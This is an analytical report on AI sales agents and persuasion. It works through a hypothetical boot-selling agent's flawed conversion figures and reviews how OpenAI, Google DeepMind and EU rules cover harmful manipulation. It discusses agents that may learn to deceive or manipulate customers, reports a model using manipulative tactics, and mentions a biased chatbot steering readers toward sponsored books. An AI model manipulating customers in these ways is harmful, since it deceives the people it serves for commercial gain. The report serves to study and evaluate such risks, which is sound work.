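| Visitors who chatted with Trailmate | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Chatters who bought boots | 4,800 (8%) | 9,600 (16%) |
| All buyers | 26,400 | 27,000 |

Trailmate's conversion rate has doubled, with no change in prices or the number of visitors. The agent's own results aren't enough to establish that the new version is twice as persuasive.

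The last row is a reason for doubt, because Trailmate's sales rose by 4,800 while the whole website's rose by only 600. Either sales to people who didn't chat happened to fall sharply, or many people who would have bought anyway were now chatting first. The second explanation looks likely once the manager learns that the chain also changed the greeting in July. Trailmate used to greet everyone after 25 seconds, but now software chooses people who seem ready to buy, such as those with boots already in their basket.

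The chain runs an experiment in the fourth quarter. The software chooses 90,000 visitors by the new rule. Before any greeting appears, the chain randomly assigns a third to no agent, a third to the old version and a third to the new one. Both versions use the same greeting and can offer the same prices. The chain counts everyone in each group, including people who ignore the greeting.

| Group | People | Buyers |
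|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30,000 | 3,300 (11.0%) |
| Old version | 30,000 | 3,600 (12.0%) |
| New version | 30,000 | 3,660 (12.2%) |

In each group, half of the people chat with the agent. Of these chatters, 15.6 percent buy with the old version and 16.0 percent with the new one. The old version sold to only 8 percent of chatters in the second quarter, so a keener audience nearly doubled its conversion rate with no change to the agent. Selection explains 7.6 points of the 8-point jump. The other 0.4 points could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the versions runs from about −0.4 to 1.2 points. The time of year probably had little effect, because the new version sold to 16 percent of chatters in both quarters.

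Trailmate does cause some sales. With the new version, 360 more people buy than with no agent, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.7. If Trailmate influences only the people who chat with it, it causes 2.4 percentage points of their 16 percent conversion rate. The manager's report had counted nearly seven sales for each one it caused.

A much more persuasive agent could have produced the same quarterly figures. Suppose 1,500 people had bought with no agent, 1,800 with the old version and 3,660 with the new one. The new version would then have caused 2,160 sales, about seven times the old version's 300. The chain would need to find out quickly whether Trailmate was giving much better advice or deceiving people.

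*Selling in the Wild* is a good guide to the practical details of such an experiment. Its design kept returning visitors in the same group and included a two-month trial run, with no agent on any site, to check the random assignment and record-keeping. Two of the 100 sites failed that check, so faulty data can undermine even a properly randomized experiment.

### Why several signs matter more than one

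Bayes' rule is easiest to use with several signs when it is written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

If the chance that a commercial system is dangerous is 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4. In the earlier example, remarkable sales figures have a likelihood ratio of 30 to 25, or 1.2, when discounts and checkout changes are common. Suppose a moderate sign has a ratio of 3 and a clear transfer result has a ratio of 12. These numbers are also invented.

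| Evidence | Ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Remarkable sales figures | 1.2 | 23% |
| One moderate sign | 3 | 43% |
| A clear transfer result | 12 | 75% |
| Three moderate signs with unrelated innocent causes | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 87% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs don't share an innocent cause. Suppose Trailmate's new version answers technical questions much better. That could increase its lift, help it outsell human staff and bring the largest gains among inexperienced customers, without manipulation. The three signs together would then justify little more concern than one, and the belief would stay near 43 percent.

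Signs are most useful in combination when one tests the innocent explanation for another. Better advice could explain a higher lift, but it should not make buyers back out when they learn how the agent works. If Trailmate's lift doubled and a third of its customers wanted their money back after reading its instructions, better advice would no longer be a plausible explanation. If hardly anyone did, the chain would have good reason to think Trailmate had become better at helping people choose boots.

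## Do AI developers' safety rules cover commercial persuasion?

No AI developer's safety rules would clearly require anyone to test a sales agent like Trailmate for dangerous persuasion. Most of the largest developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion, and Google DeepMind's includes it now. But these frameworks cover each company's most capable general-purpose models, while many sales systems are smaller, narrower or run by other companies.

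### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly restored it

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each risk from "low" to "critical". For persuasion, "medium" meant that a model was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and "critical" meant that it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to overriding persuasion.

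OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, when it announced a narrower focus in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse to be tracked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations that use its products and supporting state laws on labelling the source of content.

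OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and EU law, has since brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks. Its examples include influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but not selling. The framework sets out numbered tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks. It has no tiers for manipulation because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

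### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it as an exploratory level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. Before releasing such a model, Google would need a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The revision also introduced lower levels for some risks that are significant but not severe, though not for manipulation.

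Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in Britain. Some chatted with a model that tried to change their opinion and could use a list of manipulative tactics. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro had more influence than the flashcards. It did not do significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it scored far below the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets slightly below the critical level. The report gives no figure for that threshold.

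The comparison between the two models was not very sensitive. Even if all 421 people in the chat condition had talked to each model, the researchers could reliably have detected only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more in petition signing, assuming about half of people signed.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when it was only told to help someone make a decision. This had little effect on the result, because Google DeepMind mainly judges a model by how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. By the same standard, a sales agent that became more manipulative without selling more would look no more dangerous.

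The much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards, also gave participants a chance to back their opinions with money.

| Domain | What the model argued for | How people could commit money | More commitments than with the cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Supporting or opposing a policy | Donate from a bonus of $3 | No significant difference |
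| Finance | Putting more of an imaginary $1,000 into a safe or a risky fund | Invest an extra $1 in the same way | Yes |
| Health | One of two invented supplements | Give up some of a bonus for a trial | No significant difference |

The supplement trial most resembled an ordinary purchase, so the study is mild evidence against the idea that a persuasive prompt alone can sell anything. But in both Google DeepMind studies, the researchers used instructions to make the model manipulative. Neither tested a model that had learned from its own successes, as a model does in conversion training.

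Google DeepMind is still developing the tests. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company will next look at audio, video, images and AI agents, and is exploring how to study deeply held beliefs ethically. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation.

### Other developers and the European Union

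*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with safety frameworks, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI. None of these three had a threshold for persuasion in its 2025 framework. Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, while Meta's covered such weapons and cyberattacks. xAI focused on malicious use, such as help with making weapons, and on losing control of a model.

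The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by treating harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It describes this manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The definition doesn't require a political motive, so it could include commercial persuasion, but the scale has to be large. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that follow the Code defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

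### Three commercial systems

An ad-ranking model such as Meta's GEM would trigger none of these rules. GEM predicts clicks and purchases, whereas Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code both concern models that can do many things. People don't talk to GEM, so it can't change their beliefs in conversation. If it learned to find gullible people for misleading ads, the EU's AI Act might apply. The Act prohibits using any kind of AI model to exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out.

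AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model, would also fall outside these rules because it is small and does only one job. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if a leading general-purpose model wrote the ads. Google would test such a model before its first release, but the manipulation level concerns people who interact with the model directly, not people who read a headline it wrote. Akbulut and colleagues also left out the use of AI to write manipulative material for campaigns.

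If Google trained a version of Gemini on ad clicks, its framework would require it to first check whether the new version was materially more capable, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Getting better at writing headlines would hardly affect the model's scores in mathematics or coding. Google may also run short versions of its manipulation tests at this stage, but the framework doesn't require them.

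A sales agent that another company has fine-tuned is the most important case, because it holds whole conversations and can learn from their results. Javo's developer started from Qwen3-32B, an open model made by Alibaba, which is not among the twelve companies on METR's list. EU rules would probably not cover Javo's developer either. Under guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning Javo took 2,240 chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²¹ operations, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. Training Qwen3-32B took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent as much computing power.

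A company could instead fine-tune a model that OpenAI hosts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the revised Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The newer governance framework partly addresses this for models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI commits to reassessing a model if further training materially changes its abilities, or if the way OpenAI builds it into its own products materially increases the risk. A sponsored agent inside ChatGPT could conceivably meet the second condition, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

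Existing tests are more relevant to an agent that relies on a prompt alone, like the one that steered readers towards sponsored books. Google DeepMind's researchers also used prompts, so their results are a fair guide to what such an agent could do.

### Should safety frameworks cover these systems?

One argument for leaving commercial persuasion to product policy is that its harm is less severe and more spread out than the harm safety rules target. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or cause $1 billion in losses. A sales agent that talked a million people into wasting $150 each on boots would cost them $150 million, spread over a million separate sales. Most of those people could return the boots, and consumer protection agencies and advertising rules already deal with dishonest selling. Similarly, Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest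 protection against theft for highly manipulative models because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

A test before release also can't show who will use a model or how many people they will reach. Monitoring can, which is a good reason for OpenAI to prefer it. But developers can only monitor models that run on their own computers. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, train it to sell and run it elsewhere, and Alibaba couldn't see its messages to customers.

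Harm can also be reversed only if somebody notices it, and few of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot about books realized it was biased. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are "mundane and reversible" but doesn't expect the threat to stay that way as models improve. If he is right, developers should keep measuring persuasion while it is still fairly harmless, because a company that has stopped measuring may not notice when that changes.

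People who want the finished system tested can cite Javo, which scored much higher with simulated customers than the Qwen model it started from. Testing Qwen alone would have underestimated it. Developers make some allowance for this. Google DeepMind gives a model extra tools and computing power during tests to estimate what other people might build with it, and OpenAI treats a test result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability. But giving a model extra tools doesn't closely reproduce the effect of training it on 4.6 million sales conversations, as Javo was.

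A rule on commercial persuasion would make more sense if it covered only agents that learn from recorded sales and talk to very large numbers of people. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, and most of the results are harmless. Javo itself made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2. Covering every customer service bot would waste a lot of money, and compliance would probably become a formality.

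For those, a basic test would be cheap. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in persuasion rates between the trained agent and the original model takes about 1,600 people per group, if about half of them take the action the model promotes. Recruiting 3,200 people would cost about $7,600 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, which is a small sum for a company whose agent serves millions of visitors. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its studies, so the company wouldn't have to design the test from scratch.

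This reasoning is much weaker for ad-ranking models, which produce no arguments to test. For those models, the important questions are whom the ads reach and what happens to those people, and the platform's own experiments and complaint records are better suited to answering them. For sales agents, the company that does the training would have to be responsible for testing, because the original developer may never see the finished agent and outsiders usually can't access it.
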